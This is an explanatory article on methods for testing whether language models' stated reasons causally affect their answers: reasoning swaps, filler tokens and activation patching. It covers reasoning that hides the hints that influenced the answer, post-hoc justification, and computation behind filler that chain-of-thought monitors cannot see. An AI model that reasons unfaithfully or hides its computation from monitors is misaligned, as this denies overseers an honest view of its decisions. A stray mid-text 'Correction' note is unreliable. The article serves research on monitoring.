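# Random-substitute tests of whether an AI's stated reasons affect its answers

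## What replacing a reason with a random one can show

A language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. It often gives a reason with its answer. The reason can be a few sentences of explanation, pages of working, or a passage cited from a document. Readers use these reasons to decide whether to believe an answer, and the companies that build the largest models read them to catch misbehaviour. Both uses assume that the reason affected the answer. Researchers can test this assumption by replacing the reason with something random and checking whether the answer changes.

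Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, ran a simple version of this check on four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects, and wrote out its reasoning before each answer. The researchers then randomly swapped the reasoning between questions, so a model might have to answer a chemistry question after reading reasoning about contract law. Llama 3 8B kept its original answer on 47% of the questions, Qwen 2.5 7B on 38%, Llama 2 7B on 27% and Falcon 3 7B on 25%.

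An answer that survives the swap doesn't tell us much yet. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that guessed at random after the swap would repeat its original answer about a quarter of the time. Falcon's 25% is roughly what we would see if the foreign reasoning had wiped out everything the model knew about the question. Llama 3's 47% needs another explanation. Perhaps the model could have answered many of these questions without reasoning, and the original text had no effect on its answers. Or perhaps it ignored the mismatched text and worked the question out again, in which case the original reasoning may have affected its first answer.

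The answers that did change are also hard to interpret. Falcon's accuracy fell from 70.5% to 23.7% after the swap. Its own reasoning may have raised its accuracy by 47 points. Alternatively, Falcon might have scored 65% with no reasoning, and the text about the wrong question lowered its score from there. The swap alone cannot distinguish these explanations, so a proper test needs more than two conditions.

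### Load-bearing and faithful reasons

A stated reason is anything a model or a researcher offers as the basis for an answer. It may be a rationale, a cited passage, a feature inside the model that a researcher has labelled, or a chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020), by Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, gives an example. The question is what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, the answer is "have fun", and the stated reason is that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time.

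That reason sounds sensible, but it may not be true of the model. An explanation is faithful when it correctly describes what produced the answer. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) define faithfulness in nearly the same terms in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts Jacovi and Goldberg's earlier view that it comes in degrees. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning models, notes that there is no agreed way to measure faithfulness. It instead tests two things that an outsider can check, which are whether the output is consistent with itself and whether the reasoning has a causal influence on what comes after.

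A substitute can test only whether a stated reason causally influences the answer. A stated reason is load-bearing when replacing its content changes the result by more than a matched substitute would. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) uses the term more loosely, calling reasoning load-bearing when accuracy is high with it and collapses without it. On puzzles that require tracing six links of ownership, the accuracy of three of its models fell from 95–100% to 35–48% when they had to answer without reasoning. That is strong evidence that the models needed to write something, but it doesn't show whether they needed to write those particular words, which is what the stricter definition is meant to capture.

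A stated reason can affect a model's answer and still omit something else that influenced it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B exam questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, for instance that a professor thinks the answer is B. They found 40 questions on which the hint raised the chance of the hinted answer by more than ten percentage points, and for each they picked one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Then they pasted the opening sentences of that chain under the same question with the hint removed, and let the model continue 100 times. The more of the old reasoning they pasted in, the more often the model arrived at the hinted answer. There is no reason to expect text unrelated to the hint to favour that answer in particular, so the content of the reasoning was steering the model, even though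 it never mentioned the hint.

The same gap appears when the model cannot do the task without reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families, keeping only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right answer directly. It then compared how often the model answered correctly with and without a given fact in the prompt. As an invented example, if a model makes the right diagnosis 50% of the time when the prompt gives the patient's sex and 40% of the time when it does not, then at least a fifth of its correct diagnoses (10 out of 50) depended on that fact. On a hard medical task, at least 19% of correct responses depended on the patient's sex, and the models almost never mentioned this influence in their reasoning.

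Not everyone would call such reasoning unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also finds that chains of thought which never mention a hint have a causal effect on the answer, and argues from this that omitting a hint is not enough to show that the reasoning is unfaithful. The argument has some merit, since no readable text could list everything that went into a computation. Bürger and colleagues accept this and ask only that the reasoning name the key factors. The dispute is then about which factors are key. A fact that decides a fifth of the correct diagnoses seems to me hard to leave out, though there is room for doubt.

 

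[Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "A fact that decides a fifth of the correct diagnoses is hard to leave off the list."]

In post-rationalization, the model produces the answer first and attaches a reason or citation afterwards. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) studies a question about a car wash 100 metres away. Claude Sonnet 4.5 confidently answered "walk" and gave a fluent justification, although the car has to be there to be washed. People do something similar. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, cites experiments in which people gave convincing reasons for choices that the experimenters had secretly switched.

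What a swap can test depends on whether the reason comes before or after the answer. If the model writes its answer first, the reason cannot have affected that answer, and replacing the reason only shows how a later reader responds. If the reason comes first, it could have affected the answer, but the model may still have determined the answer internally before writing any of the reason. A reason written after the answer was determined can still happen to be true.

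### The four conditions of a full test

A full test runs the same questions under four conditions:

- the original reason, as the model gave it;
- no reason, so that the model answers directly;
- a random substitute, which keeps some properties of the reason and drops its specific content;
- the original reason again, unedited, to measure how much results move by themselves.

The first three conditions give three differences, in accuracy or any other score:

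Total effect = result with the original reason − result with no reason

Presence effect = result with the random substitute − result with no reason

Content effect = result with the original reason − result with the random substitute

The presence and content effects add up to the total effect. In an invented example, a model scores 60% with no reason, 78% with a random one and 84% with the original. The total effect is 24 points, of which 18 are presence and 6 are content. A researcher who compared only the original reason with no reason would attribute all 24 points to the model's argument. If the random reason had lowered the score to 45%, the presence effect would be −15 points and the content effect 39, and much of that 39 would reflect harm from the random reason.

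*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) ran the first three conditions on real data. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 judged how far off a forecast of a household's weekly electricity use was. They saw the forecast and the figures behind it, with either no explanation, the explanation for that forecast, or the explanation for a different week. Accuracy was 45.0% with no explanation, 45.8% with the wrong week's and 47.9% with the right one. The presence effect was therefore 0.8 points and the content effect 2.1, neither distinguishable from zero. Confidence, on a scale of one to five, rose from 3.81 with no explanation to 3.90 with the wrong one and 3.95 with the right one. The explanations were for another program's forecasts, so the experiment tests how models respond to reasons they are given, not whether their own reasons affect their answers.

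The unedited re-run matters because models do not always produce the same output for the same input, even on settings meant to ensure it. In *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, Zhang and Wu (2026) had DeepSeek V4 Flash check proposed answers against evidence, with a rationale attached. When they re-ran 400 items unchanged, 3 answers and 6 verdicts on whether the evidence supported the answer changed. On MuSiQue, the hardest of their three question sets by accuracy, the verdict changed on 3% of items in the re-run and on 4% when they only reworded the rationale, so rewording had almost no effect beyond the variation seen in the re-run.

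Their MuSiQue results also show that an average can hide changes in individual verdicts. Removing the rationale raised the share of "supported" verdicts only from 85.5% to 86.5%, but it changed the verdict on 14% of the items. The changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out.

### Why deletion is not enough

Deleting a reason removes its argument, but it also shortens the text and removes the familiar format and the extra computation that a model performs for each additional piece of text. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that decide whether to intervene, points out that cutting reasoning off halfway cannot show whether a model depends on the content or just on having a stretch of reasoning there. Using neutral text of the same length as a control, it found that the content had a measurable but modest influence.

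A random reason serves the same purpose as a placebo in a drug trial. *Form, Not Content?* (2026), a study of small code-writing models that learn from their errors, concludes that if a substitute with the same form but none of the content works as well as the original, we cannot attribute the result to the content.

A substituted reason may itself affect the answer, whereas deleting the original reason adds nothing new. The two tests belong together, and the presence effect is the difference between their results.

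### Tokens, activations and patching

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, in a series of layers. A direction is a vector of such numbers that researchers take to represent a concept, and adding it to the activations should make that concept stronger. Activation patching copies activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026), copying activations from prompt B's run into prompt A's at the start of the model's hidden reasoning changed the answer to B's in 90% of cases, but copying them near the end almost never did.

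### What each substitute keeps

| Substitute | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Filler, such as dots or neutral sentences | Length and position | Anything about the question |
| Scrambled words or sentences | Vocabulary and length | Order, and with it the argument |
| A reason from another item | Fluency, form and often the subject | The link to this question |
| A plausible but wrong reason | Topic, style and apparent relevance | Correctness |
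| A random internal direction | The size and place of the change | The concept |

*What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) scrambles reasoning to different degrees. It shuffles sentences, masks 30% or 50% of the concept words, and separately deletes every sentence that declares the answer. Deleting those sentences removed little or none of the benefit of reasoning, which rules out the explanation that reasoning helps because the model copies the answer from the last line.

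A reason taken from another item is not a neutral placebo. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 models to judge answers to questions about images. Generic text written like an explanation barely changed the verdicts. An explanation from another item in the same field made all 14 judges more inclined to reject answers, and wrongful rejections of correct answers rose by 30.7 percentage points from 23.3%. The judges apparently treated the mismatch as evidence against the answer. Part of any large content effect measured against such a substitute would therefore come from the mismatch.

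Substituting a plausible but wrong reason tests something different from substituting a random one. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), GPT-5 made small edits to a model's reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. A model that follows the edited reasoning is sensitive to what it reads, but may not have needed the original. A bad argument can change a model's answer even when the model could have reached that answer without the original reasoning.

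Inside the model, the substitute can be a random direction of the same size as the one under test, or activations from another question. Zhang and colleagues also trained versions of their four models to reason in hidden vectors instead of words, then swapped those vectors between questions. This changed only 8–23% of the answers and barely affected accuracy, whereas swapping written reasoning changed 53–75% of answers.

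### Use, training and description

Giving a finished model a random reason tests whether it uses the reason when answering, not whether it needed such text in training. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on worked solutions to school mathematics problems after shuffling a tenth of the tokens in part of each solution. The models were nearly as accurate as those trained on clean solutions, although none of the solutions they wrote passed a formal check. So learning the task did not require sound reasoning. The finished models may still depend heavily on the unsound text they write, but only replacing that text when they answer would show this.

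Neither experiment settles whether the text describes the model's computation. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) damage single steps of reasoning and watch what the model does next. They claim only that the text affects the answer, and leave open whether it describes the computation accurately. Testing that takes a different kind of experiment. Siegel and colleagues insert a random word into the question and check whether the words that change a model's answer also appear in its explanation.

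*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) points out that random text is of little help here because it does not work as an explanation, so it cannot serve as a clear example of an unfaithful one. The study instead edits the model's knowledge so that one copy has Berlin stored as the capital of France and another has London. Both copies should answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital, but the explanation that is faithful to one copy is unfaithful to the other.

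## Explanations swapped between the examples in a prompt

Few-shot prompting means putting a handful of solved examples in a model's prompt before a new question. The model picks up the task from these examples without further training. In the simplest version, each example is a question and its answer. Researchers can also add an explanation between the question and the answer in each example.

This layout makes random substitution easy. A researcher can keep the questions and answers in place and move only the explanations, so that each answer appears next to the reasons for a different one. If accuracy on the test questions does not drop, the model did not need each explanation to fit its example. The swap tests only the explanations that the researcher supplies. If the model also explains its own answer to the test question, the swap cannot show whether that explanation affects the answer.

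### Random labels

In an influential experiment, reported in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the answers in the examples instead of the explanations. They showed each model 16 examples, such as reviews marked "positive" or "negative", and swapped the correct labels for labels drawn at random from the same set. They tested six models, ranging from 774 million parameters to the 175 billion of GPT-3, on up to 26 datasets. Each model answered by two methods, choosing the label that was most probable given the text and choosing the label that made the text most probable. In nearly all of the 12 combinations of model and method, random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

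Other substitutions lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with random sentences from an outside collection lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in three of the four setups compared. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to choose a label given the text. Min and colleagues concluded that examples help mainly by showing the model what the texts look like, which labels exist and how the two are laid out. In other words, the examples had a large presence effect, and pairing texts with the correct labels added only a small content effect.

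*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022), a reply, argues that these averages hid large differences between datasets and setups. It measures the loss with what it calls the Ground-truth Label Effect Ratio:

Ratio = (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with random labels) / (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with no examples)

This is the content effect divided by the total effect, limited to between 0 and 1. A value of 0 means random labels work as well as correct ones, and 1 means they remove the whole benefit of the examples.

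In the study's results for one set of reviews, the ratio varies widely between models. GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, scored 74.5% with no examples, 88.3% with correct labels and 84.9% with random ones, a ratio of 0.24. The smaller GPT-J, with 6 billion, scored 75.5% with no examples and 90.3% with correct labels, but only 53.6% with random ones. Its raw ratio is 2.5, which the upper limit reduces to 1. The limit therefore hides that GPT-J scored 22 points lower with random labels than with no examples.

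The study also fitted a line to accuracy against the percentage of wrong labels. Across 17 datasets, accuracy fell by an average of 0.309 points for each percentage point of wrong labels, or roughly 31 points between all correct and all wrong. Individual datasets ranged from a slight rise in accuracy to a fall of 0.815 points per percentage point.

The steepest slope came from a hate-speech dataset, where part of the loss in accuracy has little to do with how labels are paired with examples. The classes in that dataset are very unequal in size, but labels drawn evenly at random make them look equally common. Random labels lowered GPT-NeoX's accuracy from 85.0% to 71.3%. Shuffling the correct labels among the examples keeps each class as common as before, and with shuffled labels the model scored 89.5%, higher than with the correct ones. Pairing did matter on the reviews, where shuffling lowered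 GPT-J's accuracy from 90.3% to 64.0%.

### Swapped and foreign explanations

Swapping explanations within a dataset resembles shuffling labels. Lampinen and colleagues used explanations from other items in this way in 2022, alongside scrambled ones. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, ran the swap with four models: GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral 7B. They used six benchmarks:

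- ECQA, multiple-choice questions that need common sense;
- e-SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither;
- SNARKS, where it picks the sarcastic sentence out of two;
- Boolean expressions, such as "not True and True", which it evaluates as true or false;
- causal judgement, where it predicts how a typical person would answer a question about what caused an event in a story;
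- GSM8K, school mathematics problems.

People had written explanations for the first two benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini and each of the tested models wrote explanations for all six benchmarks. Each prompt held six examples, chosen from questions the model had got wrong without examples.

The researchers told the model the correct answer and had it explain that answer, so even a model's own explanations are not its reasons for an answer it gave. They also tried the explanations in which the models had defended their wrong answers. With randomly chosen examples, accuracy was higher with the explanations of the correct answers, by 4.7 points on average across the five benchmarks other than mathematics and by 17.7 points on the Boolean expressions.

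Dhaini and colleagues kept each example's question and answer but replaced its explanation with a random one from the same dataset. In a more extreme version, they took the explanations from a different dataset, so examples of sarcasm came with explanations of Boolean expressions. They ran this version only with explanations written by GPT-4o-mini or o3-mini.

Each pair of figures in the table gives the accuracy in per cent, first with the explanations in their proper places and then with them swapped. The second column is for the same examples without explanations. The last column gives the change in percentage points when the explanations came from another dataset. All figures are averages over the four models and five runs.

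| Benchmark | No explanations | Model's own | Human | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini | Foreign (change) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense (ECQA) | 80.4 | 76.5 → 70.3 | 77.4 → 77.6 | 77.0 → 64.6 | 76.2 → 76.0 | −8.1 |
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 73.7 | 71.3 → 66.0 | 76.2 → 65.6 | 74.3 → 58.1 | 72.1 → 59.3 | −11.3 |
| Sarcasm (SNARKS) | 61.4 | 55.2 → 61.5 | – | 79.2 → 75.9 | 81.6 → 75.5 | −10.1 |
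| Boolean expressions | 73.2 | 86.9 → 77.1 | – | 92.6 → 74.5 | 91.0 → 84.0 | −9.0 |
| Causal judgement | 62.6 | 63.3 → 57.9 | – | 62.6 → 54.0 | 63.4 → 56.0 | −2.9 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 76.5 | 76.3 → 74.1 | – | 70.4 → 68.1 | 70.6 → 65.8 | −3.5 |

Swapping explanations between the examples in a prompt usually lowered accuracy. The average drop was 10.2 points with GPT-4o-mini's explanations, 6.4 with o3-mini's and 3.8 with the models' own. With human explanations, which were available for two benchmarks, it was 5.2. Explanations taken from a different dataset lowered accuracy by 7.5 points on average, so they were not clearly worse than explanations swapped within the same dataset.

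Similar losses can reflect either a lost benefit or added harm, depending on how well the models did without explanations. On the Boolean expressions, GPT-4o-mini's explanations raised accuracy by 19.4 points, and swapping them removed all but 1.3 points of that gain. On the sentence pairs, the proper explanations added only 0.6 points, so nearly all of the 16.2 points lost in the swap were harm done by the wrong explanations. On the sarcasm task, the explanations added 17.8 points, and 14.5 of those remained after the swap.

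Explanations of the wrong sentences probably helped the models spot sarcasm because these prompts got them to write their own explanations before answering. With no examples, the models scored 75.2% on this task when told to think step by step, almost exactly what they scored with swapped explanations from GPT-4o-mini or o3-mini. Even when the examples contained explanations of Boolean expressions, the models scored roughly 8 to 10 points higher than without explanations.

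The models' own explanations, by contrast, did not help on sarcasm even when each was paired with its own example. This may be because those prompts asked for the answer before the explanation. If so, much of the benefit on this task comes from what the model writes about the test question, which the experiment did not vary.

Swapped explanations can also contradict the answers beside them. In one Boolean prompt that the study prints in full, three of the six explanations lead to the opposite of the answer that follows, although GPT-4o-mini still got the test question right. Such contradictions must be common when there are only two possible answers. They may account for part of the 18-point loss on this benchmark, but swapping o3-mini's explanations should produce about as many contradictions, and there the loss was only 7 points.

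The commonsense results are the least stable. With GPT-4o-mini's explanations matched to the correct examples, Mistral's accuracy had a standard deviation of 17 points across the five runs. The models also scored lower with every kind of explanation than the 80.4% they reached without any. Swapping the human explanations did not reduce accuracy, but they had not improved it on this benchmark even when matched correctly.

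Explanations did not help in mathematics either, and swapping them had little effect. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) offers a reason, finding that recent strong models tend to ignore the reasoning in worked mathematics examples and use them mainly as a guide to the answer's format, though weaker models may still benefit. *From Harm to Help* (2025) reports that reasoning models sometimes copy steps or even the conclusion from an example whose wording resembles the test question. A model that ignores the examples will give the same answers after a swap, but one that copies from them might even do better if the swap removes a misleading explanation.

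Dhaini and colleagues also tested whether more faithful explanations make better examples. They scored the models' own explanations with two automatic measures. One edits the explanation to support a different answer and checks whether the model's answer changes to match. The other averages three checks, including a similar one. Compared with choosing explanations at random, choosing the highest-scoring ones raised accuracy by about one point on average, and choosing the lowest-scoring ones reduced it by about four.

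However, the two measures gave conflicting results for about half of the explanations, and some changes in accuracy were much larger than the averages. In mathematics, choosing explanations by the first measure raised Llama 70B's accuracy by 37 points and lowered Mistral's by 40. An explanation's usefulness as an example is therefore poor evidence that it is faithful.

### The shuffled-pairing control

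None of these swaps reduced accuracy to chance, but a control with a similar name did. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) trained small language models on artificial data in which each example had one of eight hidden states, a rationale describing it and an answer that followed from it. They added a training objective so that a simple classifier could recover the answer from the model's activations over the rationale. The classifier scored 100% on correctly paired data, but between 10% and 13% when the researchers paired each rationale with a random answer, close to the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight options.

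The control is too weak to support the paper's conclusion that the classifier reads the content of the rationale and has not just memorised surface patterns. When the researchers draw the "right" answer at random, any prediction will match it about one time in eight, whether the classifier understood the rationale, memorised its wording or ignored it.

The results support this, since a model trained without the extra objective also fell to about 13% in its written answers, although the paper describes it as having stopped reading the rationales. The control can expose a leak, in which the classifier picks up the answer from the answer text itself. In the swap by Dhaini and colleagues, by contrast, the test question keeps its true answer, so accuracy can stay high if the explanations do not matter.

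Better evidence comes from experiments in which the rationale points to a definite answer. Ananthula and Kumarappan replaced one example's rationale with another's. In the model trained with an extra objective, the classifier followed the new rationale in every case, compared with 8% of cases in the model trained without it. Activation patching over the rationale after the first of the model's two layers changed the written answer to match the patched-in rationale in 73–89% of cases with the extra objective and 31% without it. In these small models, the content of the rationale therefore affected the answer.

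A further test used GPT-2 and Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The researchers paired correct proofs with rationales for rejecting them, and faulty proofs with rationales for accepting them. The verdict of a classifier trained on the activations over the rationale matched the rationale in all 200 cases and almost never matched the proof. A second classifier, trained on the activations over the proof, did the reverse, so the verdict depended on which part of the text the classifier was trained on.

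A model can read the content of a rationale without giving a faithful one itself. In another experiment, small models labelled pieces of code with facts such as how the running time grows with the size of the input, and also described the code in prose. Classifiers recovered the labels from activations over the prose with 98.6% accuracy. Yet one model labelled a standard sorting program correctly and wrote that the code "computes the sum of a list with a single pass". The prose stated the right running time in only about 18% of the cases reviewed, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three options.

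The researchers partly caused this failure by teaching the models to write prose from examples that paired code with mismatched explanations. Even so, the activations over the prose contained the correct information while the prose itself described a different program. Making the extra objective up to 10,000 times stronger did not improve the descriptions, because that objective acted on the activations and did not reward the model for writing accurate text.

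## Reasoning replaced by filler text

Replacing the reasoning with filler tokens, such as a row of dots, removes the argument, whereas a swapped explanation still gives the model an argument, though one for another question. If a model does as well after 200 dots as after 200 words of reasoning, it did not need the content of that reasoning.

The model processes each filler dot as it would a word, so a hundred dots add a hundred rounds of calculation before the answer. The model might use these rounds to work on the question without writing out its reasoning.

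### Four ways to interfere with reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this possibility on a model with 175 billion parameters, trained to be a helpful assistant. The model answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions, writing about four sentences of reasoning each time. The researchers interfered with the reasoning in four ways:

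- They cut it off after each sentence and asked for the answer at once.
- They had another model put a mistake into one sentence, then let the original model carry on from there.
- They had a model that could not see the question reword the opening sentences, and let the original model finish.
- They replaced all of it with strings of dots, up to the length of the longest chain of thought the model had written for that question.

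Cutting the reasoning short or adding mistakes to it tests whether the model had settled on its answer before it finished reasoning. Rewording the reasoning tests whether its exact phrasing carries information a human reader would miss. Replacing it with filler text tests whether reasoning helps only because it lets the model do more computation.

The effect of cutting the reasoning varied widely between question sets. The full reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The question sets ranked in almost the same order when mistakes were added to the reasoning. In one algebra problem, the correct working led to 7.2%. After the researchers changed a 24% in the working to 20%, the model arrived at 6%, which was not among the options, and picked 4.67%. Rewording the reasoning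 barely affected accuracy.

Filler text did not raise accuracy on any question set, whatever its length. On two sets, long strings of dots lowered accuracy slightly, perhaps because such text was rare in the model's training data. The presence of extra text therefore had either no effect or a slightly negative one, and any benefit from the reasoning came from its content. Most of the evidence for this comes from the algebra problems, where reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. On the other seven sets, reasoning changed accuracy by less than five points, so there was little benefit for filler to reproduce.

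### Scores that partly measure accuracy

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes using a quicker score, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. They took a high share as a sign that the reasoning came after the fact. On seven of the eight question sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion. They concluded that larger models tend to produce less faithful reasoning.

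Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) object in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* that this score depends heavily on how good the model is at the task. In the 2023 experiment, for example, the large model was right on 96% of the easiest science questions both with and without reasoning, so it must have given the same answer on at least 92% of them, whatever role its reasoning played.

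Weak models can also score high, because some of them pick the same letter regardless of the question. Bentham and colleagues corrected for this habit in three families of open models, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters:

Corrected score = (share of answers that are the same with and without reasoning) / (share of answers that keep the same letter when the options are reshuffled)

Accuracy accounted for only 2.5% of the variation in the original score but 74% of the variation in the corrected one. But the correction itself creates part of that correlation. When four options are reordered, a perfect model keeps the same letter only a quarter of the time, so its corrected score is 100/25, or 4. A model that always answers "A" gets 100/100, or 1. The objection is still sound, because the science questions show the same dependence on accuracy without any correction. It applies to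 the same-answer score but not to the filler test, which measured accuracy directly.

### Filler in newer models

In 2024, Pfau and colleagues showed that small models can learn to use filler text when trained on it. Greenblatt found in 2025 that recent large models benefit from it without such training. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda then tested 13 frontier models in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026).

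The models multiplied four-digit numbers, evaluated nested arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations, or counted the variables in a piece of code. Each task used the same 1,000 problems in every condition. The 17 types of filler included counting, digits of pi, Fibonacci numbers, animal names, dots, the word "pause" and random tokens. Each type used the same sequence for every problem, so it could not contain a hint about any particular answer.

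In the main comparison, the prompt held ten solved examples with filler between each question and its answer. The researchers put the same filler after the new question, followed by "Answer:", so the model only had to write the number. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the ten models that allowed this set-up, first without filler and then with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler.

| Model | Nested arithmetic | Multiplication |
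|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 → 57.0 | 71.8 → 81.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 → 40.2 | 61.0 → 65.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 → 61.7 | 96.0 → 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 → 32.7 | 70.6 → 77.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4 → 22.8 | 92.0 → 95.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 → 14.1 | 77.0 → 82.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4 → 12.6 | 31.5 → 35.8 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 → 13.4 | 42.2 → 39.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9 → 16.0 | 99.3 → 99.2 |
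| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 → 9.7 | 69.6 → 69.2 |

The three Claude and Gemini models gained 9 to 11 points on arithmetic, while none of the seven open models clearly gained. Several open models benefited on multiplication. The paper reports gains of up to 13 points across all its experiments.

The researchers could not write the start of the answer for the other three models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, and models sometimes reason in words despite instructions not to. The researchers discarded responses that did so, and the problems that remained were probably easier. Without a supplied start, Opus 4.5 wrote out reasoning in about 60% of its responses, and its accuracy on the rest was 67.4%. With the start supplied, its accuracy was 57.0%. The selection of easier problems would have roughly doubled the apparent benefit of filler. Opus 4.6 wrote out reasoning in about 90% of its responses,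 so its apparent gain of 30 points on arithmetic is not reliable.

The best filler also depended on the prompt. Digits of pi and random numbers made Qwen3-235B worse at multiplication when the prompt had no solved examples, but better when it had ten. The types that did the most harm without examples gave the best results with ten, and the types that had helped most ranked lowest. At one filler length, 13 of the 17 types lowered accuracy without examples, but all 17 raised it with ten, by an average of 2.1 points.

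The same model improved with every type of filler when counting variables, but with none on nested arithmetic, where it was rarely right. Counting filler helped Opus 4.5 the most but did not help Qwen3-235B with ten examples. So we cannot attribute the contrast with 2023 to better models alone. Lanham and colleagues used different tasks, tested one kind of filler on one model, and gave it no solved examples that contained filler.

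### Extra calculation and other causes

The position of the filler suggests that Opus 4.5 used it to work on the question. Repeating "pause" after a multiplication problem raised accuracy by 8.9 points, but repeating it before the problem raised it by only 1.6. A model reads from left to right, so it cannot work on a question it has not reached. Removing the mention of filler from the instructions made no difference, so the gain did not depend on telling the model about it.

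Filler raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy on multiplication without examples even when the model could not use the filler to work on the question. Baherwani and colleagues tested this by restricting attention, the mechanism through which the calculations at one token draw on earlier tokens. They blocked the filler from attending to anything before it, including the question, while the answer could still attend to both. Accuracy was 57.3% with no filler, 60.9% with ordinary filler and 60.7% with blocked filler. In another run, accuracy without filler was much lower, at 41.8%, and rose to 47.2% with ordinary filler and 48.8% with blocked filler. The blocked filler may have helped by changing where the answer fell in the text or how the model spread its attention.

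Filler can also lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to reasoning. With ten examples and no filler, a locally run copy of Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% of the multiplication problems right. Fibonacci numbers and dots each added about 1.5 points, but with animal or fruit names accuracy fell to zero, and the model produced extremely long outputs instead of short answers. A mix of one quarter animal names and three quarters Fibonacci numbers was enough to cause this. A test that used only animal names would wrongly suggest that the model cannot multiply without written reasoning.

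### What happens behind the dots

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) studied what models compute while they process filler. They worked mainly with two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, and chose questions that have a hidden middle step. For example, to answer "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", the model has to recall 35 before it can add.

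With filler, DeepSeek V3's accuracy on these additions rose from 54% to about 72%. On small systems of equations, its accuracy rose from 31.1% to 61.0%, and Kimi K2's rose from 18.4% to 36.4% on a slightly easier version. Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well on the additions, while scrambled versions of the sequences were about 10 points worse. When DeepSeek V3 had to recall two facts and add them, filler raised its accuracy by only three points. Even there, filler turned about 9% of the answers from wrong to right, so it must also have turned some right answers wrong.

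To test whether the hidden work affected the answer, the researchers used a form of activation patching on 500 pairs of questions. In each pair, both questions added the same number to different facts. The researchers copied what the model had stored at 100 dots from its run on the first question into its run on the second. The dots were the same in both runs, so only the hidden content changed. The first question's answer rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's likely next tokens on the second question, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time.

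On the equations, the same procedure changed 34.7% of the answers, but only 6.4% became the donor's answer. Most of the changes only disrupted the calculation. The result is still good evidence that the answers depend on the content behind the dots, since a general disturbance would not favour the donor's answer. When DeepSeek V3 had two facts to add, the researchers could find where it stored the first one. Copying only 12 of the 53 filler positions had 93% of the effect of copying them all.

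These results do not contradict the blocked-filler result for Qwen3-235B, which came from a different model and task. Filler may help one model by giving it room to calculate and help another in a different way.

Brauer and colleagues also tried to read the hidden steps. They translated the activations at the filler positions into the words and numbers they most resembled, kept the 50 strongest for each question, and gave this list to a second model, the judge, without the question or the answer. For the additions with ten dots, the judge Claude Haiku 4.5 named the recalled fact correctly on its first guess in 74.6% of 350 cases. With the list from a different question, it was right 0.6% of the time.

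This control tests the decoding method, not the model's answers. It shows that the judge was not just guessing from the general kind of task. It cannot show whether the judge read the number itself or worked it out from other words on the list, because a list from another question changes both the number and the other words. For sums of two atomic numbers in DeepSeek V3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 named both numbers in 82.3% of cases. In a finer control, the researchers replaced those numbers on the list with random ones, and the judge still named both original numbers in 39.2% of cases, presumably from the element names that remained.

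### The same content in more words

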